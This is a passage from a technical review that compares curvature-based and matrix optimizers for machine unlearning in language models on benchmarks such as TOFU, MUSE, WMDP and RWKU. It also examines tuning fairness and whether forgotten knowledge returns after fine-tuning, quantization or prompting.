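| Llama-3.1-8B | SimNPO | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.389 | 0.632 | 0.646 |
| Qwen3-4B | NPO | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.472 | 0.557 | 0.597 |
| Qwen3-4B | SimNPO | 0.006 | 1.0 | 0.510 | 0.549 | 0.597 |

CurvDelta had higher utility than full fine-tuning in every row, by 4 to 24 percentage points, and in all six comparisons on the 5% split. Its forget quality was also usually higher, but it tied on Qwen with NPO and was lower on the larger Llama model with NPO.

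With GradDiff, CurvDelta's use of curvature preserved utility but did not keep the model from forgetting too much, because nothing in the loss limited the forgetting. On Llama-3.1-8B, full fine-tuning reduced utility to zero, while CurvDelta kept it at 0.655. But CurvDelta's forget quality was about 10⁻²²⁹, far below the model's 10⁻²⁷ before unlearning. At that value, the truth ratios of the CurvDelta model and the retrained model hardly overlapped.

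The full fine-tuning baselines may be weaker than they could be. For TOFU, Xiao and colleagues list only $\gamma$ as searched, and full fine-tuning doesn't have that setting. Zhou and colleagues ran plain SimNPO on the same 3B model and split, and it kept a utility of 0.643, compared with 0.581 in Xiao and colleagues' run and 0.657 for CurvDelta. Zhou and colleagues didn't report forget quality, so their run may have kept more utility because it forgot less.

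#### Low-curvature directions against random ones

Restricting the update might protect a model even if the restriction has nothing to do with curvature. Xiao and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2-3B with SimNPO by restricting updates to low-curvature directions, the same number of high-curvature directions, or the same number of random directions. With low-curvature updates, the model forgot more as the learning rate rose and maintained its utility. With the other two kinds, it lost utility at the highest rate and still forgot less. This is probably the cleanest evidence that curvature itself helps, because the loss and the number of available directions were the same in all three versions.

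The method also improved results with LoRA, which trains a small low-rank update in place of the full weight matrices. Xiao and colleagues applied the same projections to this update. On the same model and loss, ordinary LoRA had a forget quality of about 10⁻¹¹ and a KL divergence of 0.043 on the retain set. With the projections, the divergence fell to 0.013, meaning the model changed less on that set. Forget quality rose to about 0.005, though the model still failed TOFU's test.

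The curvature estimate did not need much data. Results for the LoRA version barely changed when Xiao and colleagues varied the retain sample from a quarter of the size of the forget set, about 100 questions, to four times its size. McKinney and colleagues had argued that curvature is useful because it can draw on the whole retain set at once, which may still be true of K-FADE.

How the optimizer applies the curvature matters more. CrispEdit, another 2026 method, uses K-FAC to filter each gradient before passing it to the optimizer. Adam then scales each weight's gradient by a different amount, which can reintroduce the directions the filter removed. On the 3B model with SimNPO, the KL divergence on the retain set was 0.62 for full fine-tuning, 0.75 for CrispEdit and 0.15 for CurvDelta. Xiao and colleagues also tested CurvDelta's own projections, using them either to filter the gradient or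 to restrict the update. At the higher of two learning rates, forget quality was 0.21 when they filtered the gradient and 0.64 when they restricted the update, with nearly equal utility.

#### Predicted and measured damage

Xiao and colleagues also checked the theory directly, which is rare, by measuring how well K-FAC predicts the damage. For nine combinations of learning rate and $\gamma$, they compared K-FAC's quadratic estimate of the KL divergence on the retain set, $\tfrac12\,\delta^\top G\,\delta$, with the divergence measured after training. The estimates were far too low. In the gentlest run, the estimate was $5 \times 10^{-10}$ and the measured value was 0.013, about 25 million times as large. In the most aggressive run, the measured value was 800,000 times the estimate. CurvDelta's upper bound on the damage holds if the quadratic model and K-FAC are both accurate. The measured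 divergence was at least 2,400 times that bound in every run.

The error varied about 30-fold between runs, so a difference in units, which would add only a constant factor, can't fully explain it. K-FAC still ranked the nine runs correctly except for one. This may be why it works in practice, since choosing between directions only requires ranking them. But K-FAC can't predict how much damage an update will do, so developers still have to check a constraint such as "keep the divergence below 0.01" by measurement.

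#### Real books

MUSE's book corpus is a harder case than TOFU because the text is real. On Llama-2-7B with SimNPO, CurvDelta reduced verbatim recall of the books, measured by ROUGE out of 100, from 99.7 to 11.6. Full fine-tuning reduced it to 23.3, and the retrained model scored 14.2. On questions about material the model should keep, CurvDelta scored 55.8 and full fine-tuning 46.8. Both were well below the retrained model's 68.6, so the protection of retained knowledge was much less complete than on TOFU.

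With NPO, full fine-tuning reduced the model's score for retained knowledge to 2.2, compared with 51.3 for CurvDelta and 59.2 for CrispEdit. CrispEdit also almost matched the retrained model's two forgetting scores, while CurvDelta overshot them. Restricting the update therefore isn't always better than filtering the gradient.

#### Protection without a curvature matrix

A much simpler calculation may give some of the same benefit. At each update, Zhou and colleagues compute the gradients of a small batch of retain examples and remove from the forget gradient the component that would change the loss on those examples to first order. They measure angles between gradients with Adam's diagonal scaling and acknowledge that this ignores correlations between weights that a richer matrix would capture.

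The method is still closely linked to curvature. If the loss on every example in the batch has zero slope along a direction, the empirical Fisher matrix built from those examples also has zero curvature along it. In effect, the method uses a very rough curvature estimate, blocking a few directions completely and leaving all others free.

On TOFU's 10% split with Llama-3.2-3B, adding the projection to SimNPO lowered extraction strength from 0.203 to 0.121 on the forget set and raised it from 0.568 to 0.622 on the retain set. Utility hardly changed. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, SimNPO caused almost no forgetting, and adding the projection made no real difference. No experiment has yet compared this method with K-FAC under the same loss and settings, so it is unclear how much of CurvDelta's gain requires a detailed curvature estimate.

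### Newton steps on the retain loss

Bui and colleagues instead take Newton steps that lower the loss on the retain set, with no forget loss. They reason that a model that minimizes the retain loss should behave like a retrained one.

The near-zero eigenvalues of the Hessian make plain Newton steps unusable. On a small image classifier, Newton's method with light damping moved the weights a distance of about 840 and left accuracy at 10%, the level of guessing among ten classes. Bui and colleagues add a penalty on the cube of the step's length:

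$$\min_\Delta \;\; g_r^\top \Delta + \tfrac12\, \Delta^\top H \Delta + \tfrac{M}{6}\, \|\Delta\|^3$$

where $g_r$ and $H$ are the gradient and Hessian of the retain loss and $M$ is a constant. This has the same effect as damping of $\tfrac{M}{2}\|\Delta\|$, which grows with the step, so nobody has to set the damping by hand. On the same classifier the step shrank to about 0.36 and accuracy on the retained images was 89%.

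The version used for language models, CuReNUS, needs less computation. It computes the product of the Hessian and a given vector without building the Hessian, which takes about as much computation as a gradient. This captures interactions between all the trained weights, including interactions across layers, which K-FAC drops, but each estimate came from only five retain examples. McKinney and colleagues rejected the approach for K-FADE because a small batch protects only the behaviour it contains.

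Bui and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on TOFU with LoRA, then unlearned the 10% split in five rounds. Their baselines included gradient descent on the retain set, which has the same objective as CuReNUS but doesn't use curvature, and SCRUB, a first-order method that pushes the model's outputs away from the original model's on the forget set and keeps them close on the retain set. The tug-of-war score combines the differences between the unlearned and retrained models on forget, retain and test questions, and a score of 1 means they match perfectly.

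| Method | ROUGE, forget set | ROUGE, retain set | Tug-of-war score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.390 | 0.573 | 1.00 |
| Original model | 0.625 | 0.587 | 0.71 |
| Gradient descent on retain set | 0.510 | 0.809 | 0.60 |
| GradDiff | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.07 |
| NPO | 0.026 | 0.028 | 0.08 |
| SCRUB | 0.539 | 0.542 | 0.72 |
| CuReNUS | 0.455 | 0.484 | 0.80 |

CuReNUS scored highest, but the original model already scored 0.71 without unlearning. GradDiff and NPO ruined the model. Other researchers have used both losses on TOFU without doing so, so these runs poorly represent first-order unlearning.

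ROUGE on the retain set rose from 0.587 to 0.809 with gradient descent but fell to 0.484 with CuReNUS. This is somewhat at odds with the theory that a second-order method should lower the retain loss more effectively than a first-order one. ROUGE isn't the loss, but the drop suggests that CuReNUS caused forgetting mainly by disturbing the weights rather than by finding a better fit to the retained data.

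CuReNUS's results were no stronger on AG-News, a dataset of news stories in four topics. For forgetting a whole topic, CuReNUS scored 0.89 on the tug-of-war measure, while DELETE, a first-order method that trains the model on new labels for the forgotten stories, scored 0.97. For forgetting a random tenth of the stories, the original model scored 0.99 without any unlearning, gradient descent on the retain set scored 0.95, and CuReNUS scored 0.90.

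## Comparisons at equal compute and equal tuning

Most of the experiments so far gave every method the same number of epochs. This ignores that a second-order step usually takes longer than a first-order one, and that ten epochs at a poor learning rate can achieve less than two at a good one. Which method does best often depends on what the experimenters hold equal. They can give every method the same running time, which lets the faster optimizer take more steps, or the same number of arithmetic operations, which removes the effect of slow code. They can also set a memory limit, which may exclude some optimizers altogether, or fix the number of tuning runs.

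Jia and colleagues ran both AdamW and Sophia, the optimizer SOUL uses, for five epochs on TOFU. They plotted accuracy on the forget set after each epoch and attributed part of SOUL's advantage to faster convergence. If the advantage came from speed, a longer AdamW run might have caught up. They may also have tuned Sophia more than AdamW. They describe Sophia's internal settings both as defaults and as the values that worked best for unlearning, but they kept AdamW's standard settings.

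Giving every method the same learning rate is not fair either. In *How Hard Can It Be?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared their first-order method with five others, training each for five epochs at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴. On a version of TOFU, one variant of their method should have improved performance on the retain set but slightly reduced it, and a smaller learning rate fixed this. A baseline could be just as sensitive to the learning rate.

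In another experiment, on an image classifier, Chen and colleagues compared methods at equal forgetting. They counted the epochs each method needed to reach a forget loss of 1.0 and compared retain-set performance at that point. This suits unlearning better than comparing methods after equal epochs, because a method can't score higher just by moving the weights further.

### The cost of fitting a curvature matrix

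K-FADE has to fit its curvature matrix before unlearning can begin. On Phi-1.5, McKinney and colleagues found that fitting EK-FAC to the full retain set took about as long as retraining the model on TOFU's fine-tuning data. Retraining is the better choice in that case, since it gives the exact answer. The comparison would be very different for a model that had learned the material in pretraining.

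Fits that used less compute lost only a little specificity. McKinney and colleagues estimate that fitting EK-FAC to 900 examples took about as long as SimNPO's ten epochs on the 10% split, and that K-FAC was slightly faster than SimNPO. But fitting time depends on the retain set, while SimNPO's time depends on the forget set. Choi and colleagues timed SimNPO on a 1B model at 4.2 minutes for the 10% split and 15 seconds for the 1% split. For a forget set as small as the 1% split, K-FAC would probably take much longer than SimNPO.

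Tuning can reverse this result. K-FADE's step size and damping can change after the fit, so trying new values takes almost no extra computation when the method uses a single step. SimNPO has to start again for each setting. Suppose a K-FAC fit takes 10 minutes and a SimNPO run on a small request takes 1 minute. With one setting, SimNPO is ten times faster. With nine settings, SimNPO needs 9 minutes and K-FAC a little over 10. For ten requests with nine settings each, SimNPO needs 90 minutes, while K-FAC still needs little more than 10 if it can reuse the same matrix. (Both methods would also need time to evaluate each setting.)

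McKinney and colleagues recommend this kind of reuse but don't report testing it on a series of requests, and there is reason to expect it to work less well there. The developer fitted the matrix while the data in later requests was still in the retain set, and in McKinney and colleagues' experiment, including forget data in the fit made updates less specific. Each update also moves the model away from the weights at which the developer measured the curvature. On WMDP, McKinney and colleagues refitted the matrix for each of K-FADE's eight steps.

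#### Larger models

For the 4,096 × 11,008 weight matrix in Llama-2-7B, K-FAC stores about three numbers per weight and EK-FAC about four, compared with two for AdamW. These numbers per weight stay the same as a model grows, provided its layers keep their proportions. The time to find the eigenvectors grows with the cube of a layer's width, so doubling the width of every layer multiplies the number of weights by four and this time by eight. Adding layers of the same width increases both in proportion to the number of layers.

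McKinney and colleagues timed EK-FAC on Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, using eight H100 GPUs and 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. Total time grew roughly in line with model size. Finding the eigenvectors took longer for the 7B model than for the 14B model, which has more layers (48 against 28) but narrower ones (13,824 against 18,944). The cubic rule predicts that this step takes about 1.5 times as long for the 7B model. The computation EK-FAC needs therefore doesn't rule it out for large models, though even K-FAC, which stores less, needed two GPUs with 80 GB of memory each to cover all the feed-forward layers of Llama-2-7B.

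### Muon, Shampoo and SOAP

In *Spectral Unlearning*, Choi and colleagues used a method that takes less compute than fitting a curvature matrix to the retain set. They kept the usual losses and replaced AdamW with one of three optimizers that treat each weight matrix as a whole.

Muon, the simplest of them, relies on the fact that any matrix can be split into pairs of input and output directions, each with a strength called a singular value. In symbols, $G = U\Sigma V^\top$, where $\Sigma$ holds the singular values. Muon sets them all to about 1 and uses $UV^\top$ as the update. Take the gradient

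$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

which has singular values 4 and 2. AdamW, reduced to the signs of the gradient, would change all four weights by the same amount. That update acts only along the stronger pair of directions. Muon's update is the identity matrix, which acts equally along both pairs and leaves the two off-diagonal weights alone.

Computing the singular values exactly would take too long, so Muon starts from a scaled-down gradient $X$ and repeatedly replaces it with $\tfrac32 X - \tfrac12 XX^\top X$. Each repetition turns a singular value $s$ into $1.5s - 0.5s^3$. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. Choi and colleagues used five repetitions.

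Shampoo keeps running averages of two products, $L$ for $GG^\top$ and $R$ for $G^\top G$, and uses the update $L^{-1/4}\, G\, R^{-1/4}$. If the averages contained only the current gradient, this would equal $UV^\top$, which is Muon's update. KL-Shampoo estimates $L$ and $R$ slightly differently. SOAP rewrites the gradient in terms of the eigenvectors of $L$ and $R$ and runs Adam there, which makes it roughly AdamW with a better choice of coordinates.

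### Five optimizers on TOFU

Choi and colleagues paired each of these three optimizers, as well as AdamW and Sophia, with each of the GradDiff, NPO and RMU losses. They trained Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion weights for ten epochs and chose the learning rate separately for each model and split. Each score is the harmonic mean of memorization, privacy and utility, as in OpenUnlearning. Scores are averaged over three random seeds, which changed the order of the data but not the starting model. The retrained models score 0.72 (1B) and 0.74 (3B).

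| Model and split | Loss | AdamW | Sophia | Muon | KL-Shampoo | SOAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, 10% | GradDiff | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| 1B, 10% | NPO | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| 1B, 10% | RMU | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 1B, 5% | GradDiff | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 1B, 5% | NPO | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1B, 5% | RMU | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
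| 3B, 10% | GradDiff | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| 3B, 10% | NPO | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| 3B, 10% | RMU | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| 3B, 5% | GradDiff | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 3B, 5% | NPO | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 3B, 5% | RMU | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

Sophia scored higher than AdamW in seven rows, tied in one and scored lower in four. On the 1% split, it scored higher in two comparisons and lower in the other four. Over all 18 comparisons, Sophia scored higher in nine and lower in eight, which doesn't support SOUL's finding that Sophia has a consistent advantage.

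SOAP scored at least as high as AdamW in every row, but its lead varied widely. With NPO on the 10% split, AdamW came close to the retrained model, and SOAP's lead was 0.005 on the smaller model and 0.002 on the larger one, both within the variation between seeds. With GradDiff on the 3B model, its lead was 0.23. SOAP had the best score less often on the 1% split, in only one of the six comparisons.

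The loss often mattered more than the optimizer. On the 10% split, every NPO run beat every GradDiff run. Choi and colleagues also asked the 3B models who wrote *Long Day's Journey into Night*. After unlearning with GradDiff, the models named someone other than Eugene O'Neill, regardless of the optimizer.

#### How far each optimizer moved the model

Some of the measured advantage probably comes from forgetting more rather than from matching the retrained model more closely. Across all the TOFU runs, the retrained models gave the forget-set answers an average probability of 0.14, compared with 0.16 for AdamW and Sophia together and 0.09 for the three matrix optimizers. A probability of 0.09 scores better than 0.16, although 0.16 is closer to the retrained models' 0.14.

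Membership inference shows a similar pattern. An attack based on the model's loss scored 0.42 on average against the retrained models, 0.52 against the AdamW and Sophia models, and 0.34 against the models trained with matrix optimizers. By this measure, the AdamW and Sophia models had on average forgotten too little and the matrix-optimizer models too much, by about the same margin. The matrix optimizers were still closer to the retrained model in 14 of 18 individual comparisons, so they had an advantage, but a smaller one than the averages suggest.

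Choi and colleagues call SOAP with RMU indistinguishable from retraining on the 3B model's 5% split because both have an overall score of 0.74. But the SOAP model scored 0.72 for memorization and 0.85 for privacy, while the retrained model scored 0.64 and 1.00. The SOAP model's higher memorization score, which reflects more forgetting, offset its lower privacy score in the average.

### Was AdamW tuned fairly?

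Every optimizer was tuned over the same nine learning rates, between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴. This tuning is fairer than in most unlearning experiments, but several of AdamW's weakest results still look like tuning failures.

The clearest case is NPO on the smaller splits. On the 1B model, Choi and colleagues list AdamW's best learning rate as 3 × 10⁻⁵ for the 10% split, but only 10⁻⁵ for the 5% and 1% splits. One would expect the smaller splits to need a higher rate, because they also give AdamW fewer steps, about 63 and 13 compared with 125 for the 10% split. AdamW usually moves a weight by at most about the learning rate per step, so over the whole run a weight could move only about 1/29 as far on the 1% split as on the 10% split.

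On the 1% split, AdamW scored 0.47 overall and 0.33 for memorization with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, while Sophia scored 0.65 and 0.56 with a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. If the search worked as described, AdamW must have done worse at 2 × 10⁻⁵ than at 10⁻⁵, which is hard to believe because the run lasted only 13 steps and AdamW was forgetting too little at the lower rate. When Choi and colleagues ran AdamW and Sophia with NPO for longer, their scores eventually rose to levels comparable with SOAP's, which also suggests that AdamW hadn't changed the weights enough in the shorter run.

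SOAP's largest lead, with GradDiff and the 3B model on the 10% split, may be partly due to a gap in the learning rates tested. AdamW's best rate there was 5 × 10⁻⁶, where it forgot little (0.25 for memorization) and kept most of its utility (0.63). The next rate tested was twice as high. GradDiff can collapse suddenly, so a better rate may lie between the two. Choi and colleagues tried 7 × 10⁻⁶ with this loss and model, but only on the 5% split.

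#### AdamW's long memory

They left the optimizers' other settings at their defaults, including the decay rates, which could matter a lot because no run was longer than 250 steps. AdamW scales each step by a running average of squared gradients with a decay of 0.999, so the average covers about 1,000 steps. Sophia and SOAP use a decay of 0.95, which corresponds to about 20 steps.

Suppose one weight's gradient has been 1 for 100 steps and jumps to 10, as can happen when GradDiff starts to diverge. Ten steps later, AdamW is moving the weight by about twice the learning rate per step, because its running average of squared gradients still consists mostly of small gradients. With SOAP's decay settings, Adam would move it by about 0.7 times the learning rate. If the gradient instead falls to 0.1, as it may when NPO takes effect, then 50 steps later AdamW moves the weight by only about 0.13 times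 the learning rate, compared with about 0.6 times with SOAP's decay settings. AdamW would therefore be too aggressive with GradDiff and too slow with NPO, which matches the experimental results.

This explanation does not depend on information about interactions between weights. Running AdamW with a decay of 0.95 would test it. Choi and colleagues varied SOAP's settings around the defaults and found no significant change, but they don't report the same check for AdamW.

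With NPO, Sophia scored within 0.02 of SOAP on both models and all three splits, although it adjusts each weight separately. It also used the same two constants as SOUL, which leave Sophia's curvature estimate with very little influence. SOAP's large lead over AdamW on the smaller NPO splits is therefore not good evidence that interactions between weights matter.

#### A reversed ranking

Tuning can matter more than the choice of method. SimNPO far outperformed NPO in Dorna and colleagues' comparison, but in Choi and colleagues' results for the 1B model's 10% split, NPO with AdamW scored 0.69 and SimNPO scored 0.45. Choi and colleagues searched for NPO's learning rate but ran SimNPO with the benchmark's standard configuration. Differences in scoring are unlikely to explain such a complete reversal.

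The eight comparisons that use RMU, or NPO on the 10% split, are cleaner. In these, SOAP's lead over AdamW ranges from −0.003 to 0.040, a fairly consistent but small improvement.

### Comparisons at equal running time

Choi and colleagues also recorded running time and memory. These figures are for the 3B model on the 10% split.

| Optimizer | GradDiff (minutes) | NPO (minutes) | RMU (minutes) | Peak GPU memory with NPO (GiB) |
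|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 8.8 | 15.7 | 5.3 | 20.6 |
| Sophia | 10.6 | 15.5 | 5.3 | 32.5 |
| Muon | 13.0 | 18.0 | 6.0 | 31.2 |
| KL-Shampoo | 15.8 | 20.2 | 6.7 | 37.3 |
| SOAP | 18.1 | 24.3 | 8.2 | 42.8 |

Sophia took only slightly longer than AdamW with NPO and RMU, consistent with Jia and colleagues' report that SOUL adds no substantial time. SOAP took about 55% longer than AdamW with those losses and twice as long with GradDiff. The loss also affected running time. RMU with SOAP was faster than GradDiff with AdamW and scored 0.72, compared with 0.38.

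The reported figures probably understate AdamW's memory use. AdamW and Sophia both keep two running averages per weight, yet Sophia used 12 GiB more. Two 16-bit averages for 3.2 billion weights would take about that much space, so AdamW's averages may have been stored outside the GPU. Sophia is therefore a better baseline than AdamW for judging SOAP's memory overhead, and SOAP used about a third more memory than Sophia.

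For NPO on this split, ten epochs with AdamW scored almost the same as ten with SOAP and took two-thirds of the time. Comparing at equal epochs would make this a tie, but AdamW would be the better choice for anyone who already knew the right learning rate. When that rate has to be found, nine SOAP runs take as long as 14 AdamW runs, so AdamW leaves time to try more learning rates or a shorter memory. However, SOAP stayed close to its best score over a wider range of learning rates in the GradDiff tests, so it may need fewer runs.

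Choi and colleagues checked their results at equal running time by continuing the AdamW and Sophia runs past the point where SOAP finished. Neither optimizer gained a lasting lead over SOAP. Both collapsed with GradDiff and slowly lost utility with RMU. They eventually approached SOAP's level with NPO, but took considerably longer.

This test is less decisive than it sounds. Training longer doesn't help once the model has forgotten too much, so a fair comparison would also try a lower learning rate or an earlier stopping point for the longer runs. Choi and colleagues don't say whether they retuned those runs. Their standard schedule also lowers the learning rate to zero by the end, so a score from the middle of a long run may be worse than the score of one planned to end there.

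### Hazardous knowledge and real people

On WMDP, Choi and colleagues compared only AdamW and SOAP, using Zephyr-7B.

| Loss | Optimizer | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 63.9% | 42.7% | 58.8% |
| GradDiff | AdamW | 29.2% | 25.7% | 45.3% |
| GradDiff | SOAP | 27.9% | 24.7% | 50.8% |
| NPO | AdamW | 51.2% | 33.8% | 54.2% |
| NPO | SOAP | 40.9% | 31.8% | 55.8% |
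| RMU | AdamW | 30.8% | 27.2% | 53.9% |
| RMU | SOAP | 30.3% | 25.8% | 54.8% |

SOAP did better here than in most of the TOFU comparisons. With NPO, it suppressed more biology knowledge than AdamW and kept a higher MMLU score. A longer AdamW step might have matched the forgetting, but it would normally have lowered MMLU further. With GradDiff, SOAP produced slightly more forgetting than AdamW and an MMLU score 5.6 points higher, so step length alone is unlikely to explain that result either.

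The RMU baseline, however, was weak. Choi and colleagues' RMU run with AdamW lost five points of MMLU, and SOAP reduced that loss to four. The published RMU model that McKinney and colleagues tested had reached the same biology accuracy while losing only about one point, so an existing first-order model did less damage than SOAP. Choi and colleagues list learning rates only for TOFU, so it is hard to judge how well they tuned AdamW on WMDP.

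RWKU, a benchmark for forgetting famous people, also tests closely related knowledge that the model should keep. With RMU on Llama-3-8B, SOAP lowered the score for the forgotten people from 0.10 to 0.09 and raised the score for related knowledge from 0.46 to 0.59. SOAP therefore substantially reduced damage to related knowledge, which MMLU can easily miss. The other losses involved a trade-off. With GradDiff, SOAP preserved more related knowledge but removed less of the target knowledge, and with NPO it removed more target knowledge but preserved slightly less related knowledge.

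### Curvature or a different measure of step size?

Even where SOAP clearly helps, curvature may not be the reason. Choi and colleagues derive the $UV^\top$ update as the small change to a weight matrix that lowers the loss fastest for its size, where size is the most the change can alter the matrix's output for any input of a fixed length. This measure suits transformers, which rescale the inputs to most of their weight matrices. AdamW, simplified to use only the sign of each weight's gradient, gives the fastest decrease when size is instead the largest change to any single weight.

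Neither measure requires information about the curvature of the loss or the model's behavior on the retain set. Muon is a first-order method with a different measure of step size. It limits the effect on every possible input equally, so it treats a direction that matters only for the forget set the same as one that the retain set depends on. K-FAC, by contrast, measures which inputs occur in the retain set and can leave the other directions free.

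Shampoo and SOAP are harder to classify. Their running averages record which weights have gradients that rise and fall together, much as K-FAC does. Choi and colleagues compared each optimizer's estimate with the actual correlations between gradients and found that SOAP's was close to the best that any product of two smaller matrices could achieve, while AdamW's and Sophia's were near zero. But, as in SOUL, the averages cover the whole unlearning loss instead of the retain set alone, and they use recorded answers instead of sampled ones. Like Adam, SOAP also divides by a square root, so a direction with 100 times the average squared gradient gets a step 10 times smaller instead of 100 times smaller.

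The TOFU scores are inconclusive. Muon and KL-Shampoo differed by less than 0.03 in every row of the table, so KL-Shampoo's record of past gradients added little to Muon's simpler rule. SOAP did better than both, most clearly with GradDiff on the 3B model. This may be because its curvature estimate is more accurate, or because it runs Adam on top of that estimate.

Another experiment shows that flattening the singular values can help without any curvature estimate. Choi and colleagues raised each singular value of the averaged gradient to a power $p$ between 0 and 1 and rescaled the update to a fixed size. The update follows the ordinary gradient at $p = 1$ and is the same as Muon's at $p = 0$. Lowering $p$ raised utility with GradDiff, with NPO and even in ordinary training on the retain set, which involves no forgetting. They report only utility here, so some of the gain with the unlearning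 losses could come from weaker forgetting. One could test curvature directly by running SOAP twice with the same loss, taking its averages from the whole unlearning loss in one run and from the retain set alone in the other.

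## Relearning, quantization and probing

The scores so far measure how a model answers ordinary questions immediately after unlearning. But anyone who downloads the model's weights can prompt it differently, train it further or compress it, and the supposedly forgotten knowledge may come back. The theory gives no reason to expect second-order methods to prevent this, since by the least-change argument, reversing an update takes no larger a change than making it.

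### Four tests for remaining knowledge

An unlearned model may have lost the knowledge, or it may only have stopped expressing it. The simplest way to check is to change the prompt. The weights stay fixed, so if the model gives a correct answer that the prompt didn't contain, it probably still had the knowledge. A wrong answer shows little, since another prompt might have produced the correct one.

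Relearning tests briefly fine-tune the unlearned model and check whether its accuracy on the forgotten material returns. If accuracy returns after training on text without the answers, the model must have kept them, but if the text contains the answers, the model may have learned them again. Giving the same training to a model retrained without the forgotten material helps to separate the two cases, but only some benchmarks, like TOFU, have such a model.

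Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, usually to save memory. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values. Suppose these values are 0.01 apart and unlearning moved a weight from 0.032 to 0.034. Both numbers round to 0.03, so quantization erases the change. Quantization adds no information to the model, so any knowledge that reappears must still have been in the weights after unlearning.

In probing, the tester trains a small classifier, called a probe, to pick out the right answer from the model's hidden states, then tries it on new questions. A probe can find knowledge that never reaches the model's output. But it can also learn to use clues in the questions themselves, so the probe should also be tested on a retrained model.

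If any of these attacks succeeds, the forgetting was at least partly suppression. If an attack fails, a stronger one might still have worked.

### SOUL and altered prompts

Jia and colleagues tested SOUL's TOFU models with added text, such as a question and answer from the retain set, that encourages a model to answer as it did before unlearning. The table shows accuracy on the forget set with and without the added text.

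| Loss | Optimizer | Ordinary prompt | Altered prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | AdamW | 72.25% | 72.25% |
| GradDiff | Sophia | 10.25% | 16.00% |
| PO | AdamW | 37.00% | 37.00% |
| PO | Sophia | 28.75% | 31.25% |
| NPO | AdamW | 16.00% | 25.00% |
| NPO | Sophia | 16.00% | 20.00% |

The Sophia models had lower accuracy than the AdamW models with every loss, which Jia and colleagues take as a sign of robustness. With GradDiff and PO, however, the AdamW models had forgotten less at the start. NPO gives the fairest comparison because both models started at 16%. With the altered prompt, the AdamW model answered 36 more of the 400 questions correctly, and the Sophia model 16 more. The final gap of five points is less than two standard errors if we treat the runs as independent samples, so it is suggestive at best.

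Chance accuracy on this measure is about 17%, so Sophia's rise from 10% to 16% with GradDiff needn't mean the model recovered any knowledge. The prompt may just have stopped it from answering with rows of braces. With NPO, Sophia's 20% is only slightly above chance, while AdamW's 25% is clearly above it. Even 25% might not be a failure, because a retrained model writes plausible answers and could also score above chance. Jia and colleagues don't report the retrained model's score.

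These prompts were also a mild attack, since nobody searched for wording that worked against a particular model. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test SOUL's robustness comprehensively.

### Fine-tuning after K-FADE

In a harder test of K-FADE, McKinney and colleagues took the Zephyr-7B models unlearned with K-FADE, RMU or ELM and fine-tuned each for 200 steps, using AdamW with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and eight sequences per step. They did this separately with general Wikipedia passages, harmless biology and virology papers, and a small part of the WMDP biology forget set.

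Nearly all of the accuracy on the hazardous biology questions returned. For RMU and ELM, even training on the Wikipedia text restored it to the original level. General Wikipedia passages are unlikely to contain many of the answers, so those models must have kept most of the knowledge. K-FADE resisted the Wikipedia text best but was still vulnerable to training on related documents, including the harmless papers, so its low score after unlearning was also mostly due to suppression.

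K-FADE's resistance to relearning from Wikipedia text fits the least-change argument. Its update was designed to barely change outputs on Wikipedia passages. Further training on such passages therefore has little to correct, so its gradient has only a small component along the update and leaves most of the update in place. This made Wikipedia an easy test of relearning from unrelated text for K-FADE. But Wikipedia was also RMU's retain set, so the choice of text can't fully explain why K-FADE did better.

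K-FADE damaged the model's ordinary knowledge of cell biology and virology. Training on harmless biology papers would repair that damage and probably restore the hazardous knowledge too. If so, adding such papers to the retain set before fitting the curvature might make K-FADE harder to reverse. McKinney and colleagues included harmless papers in the retain set for cybersecurity, but they report relearning results only for biology.

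#### Reapplying the update

A developer who controls the weights can partly restore the forgetting after fine-tuning by adding the stored unlearning update:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} + (\theta_{\text{unlearned}} - \theta_{\text{original}})$$

Adding K-FADE's update to a fine-tuned model requires one addition per weight and no new curvature fit. It lowered hazardous accuracy even in models that McKinney and colleagues had trained directly on forget-set text, and it worked better than the updates from RMU and ELM. A company that lets customers fine-tune its model could add the update before giving them access to the result. McKinney and colleagues didn't measure whether the model kept what the customer wanted it to learn. The technique doesn't help once the weights are public, and they say that K-FADE doesn't defend open-weight models.

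### Relearning after SOAP

Choi and colleagues got more encouraging results on TOFU with SOAP, which runs Adam in coordinates adapted to each weight matrix. They unlearned the 10% split, then fine-tuned each model on a random tenth of the forget set (40 questions). During relearning, they tracked extraction strength, which is high when a model can complete an answer from a short opening.

With each of GradDiff, NPO and RMU, the SOAP model ended with lower extraction strength than the AdamW model. NPO gave the lowest final values with either optimizer. The retrained model's curve shows how much any model would learn from the 40 questions. The NPO model trained with SOAP stayed close to that curve throughout, so it recovered little beyond what the questions taught it.

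A lower final score doesn't always mean slower relearning, because some models started at different levels. Before relearning, GradDiff's memorization score on the 3B model (higher means more forgetting) was 0.25 with AdamW and 0.61 with SOAP. NPO is again the fairest comparison because the two optimizers started almost level, with scores of 0.66 and 0.65 on the 3B model and 0.66 for both on the 1B model.

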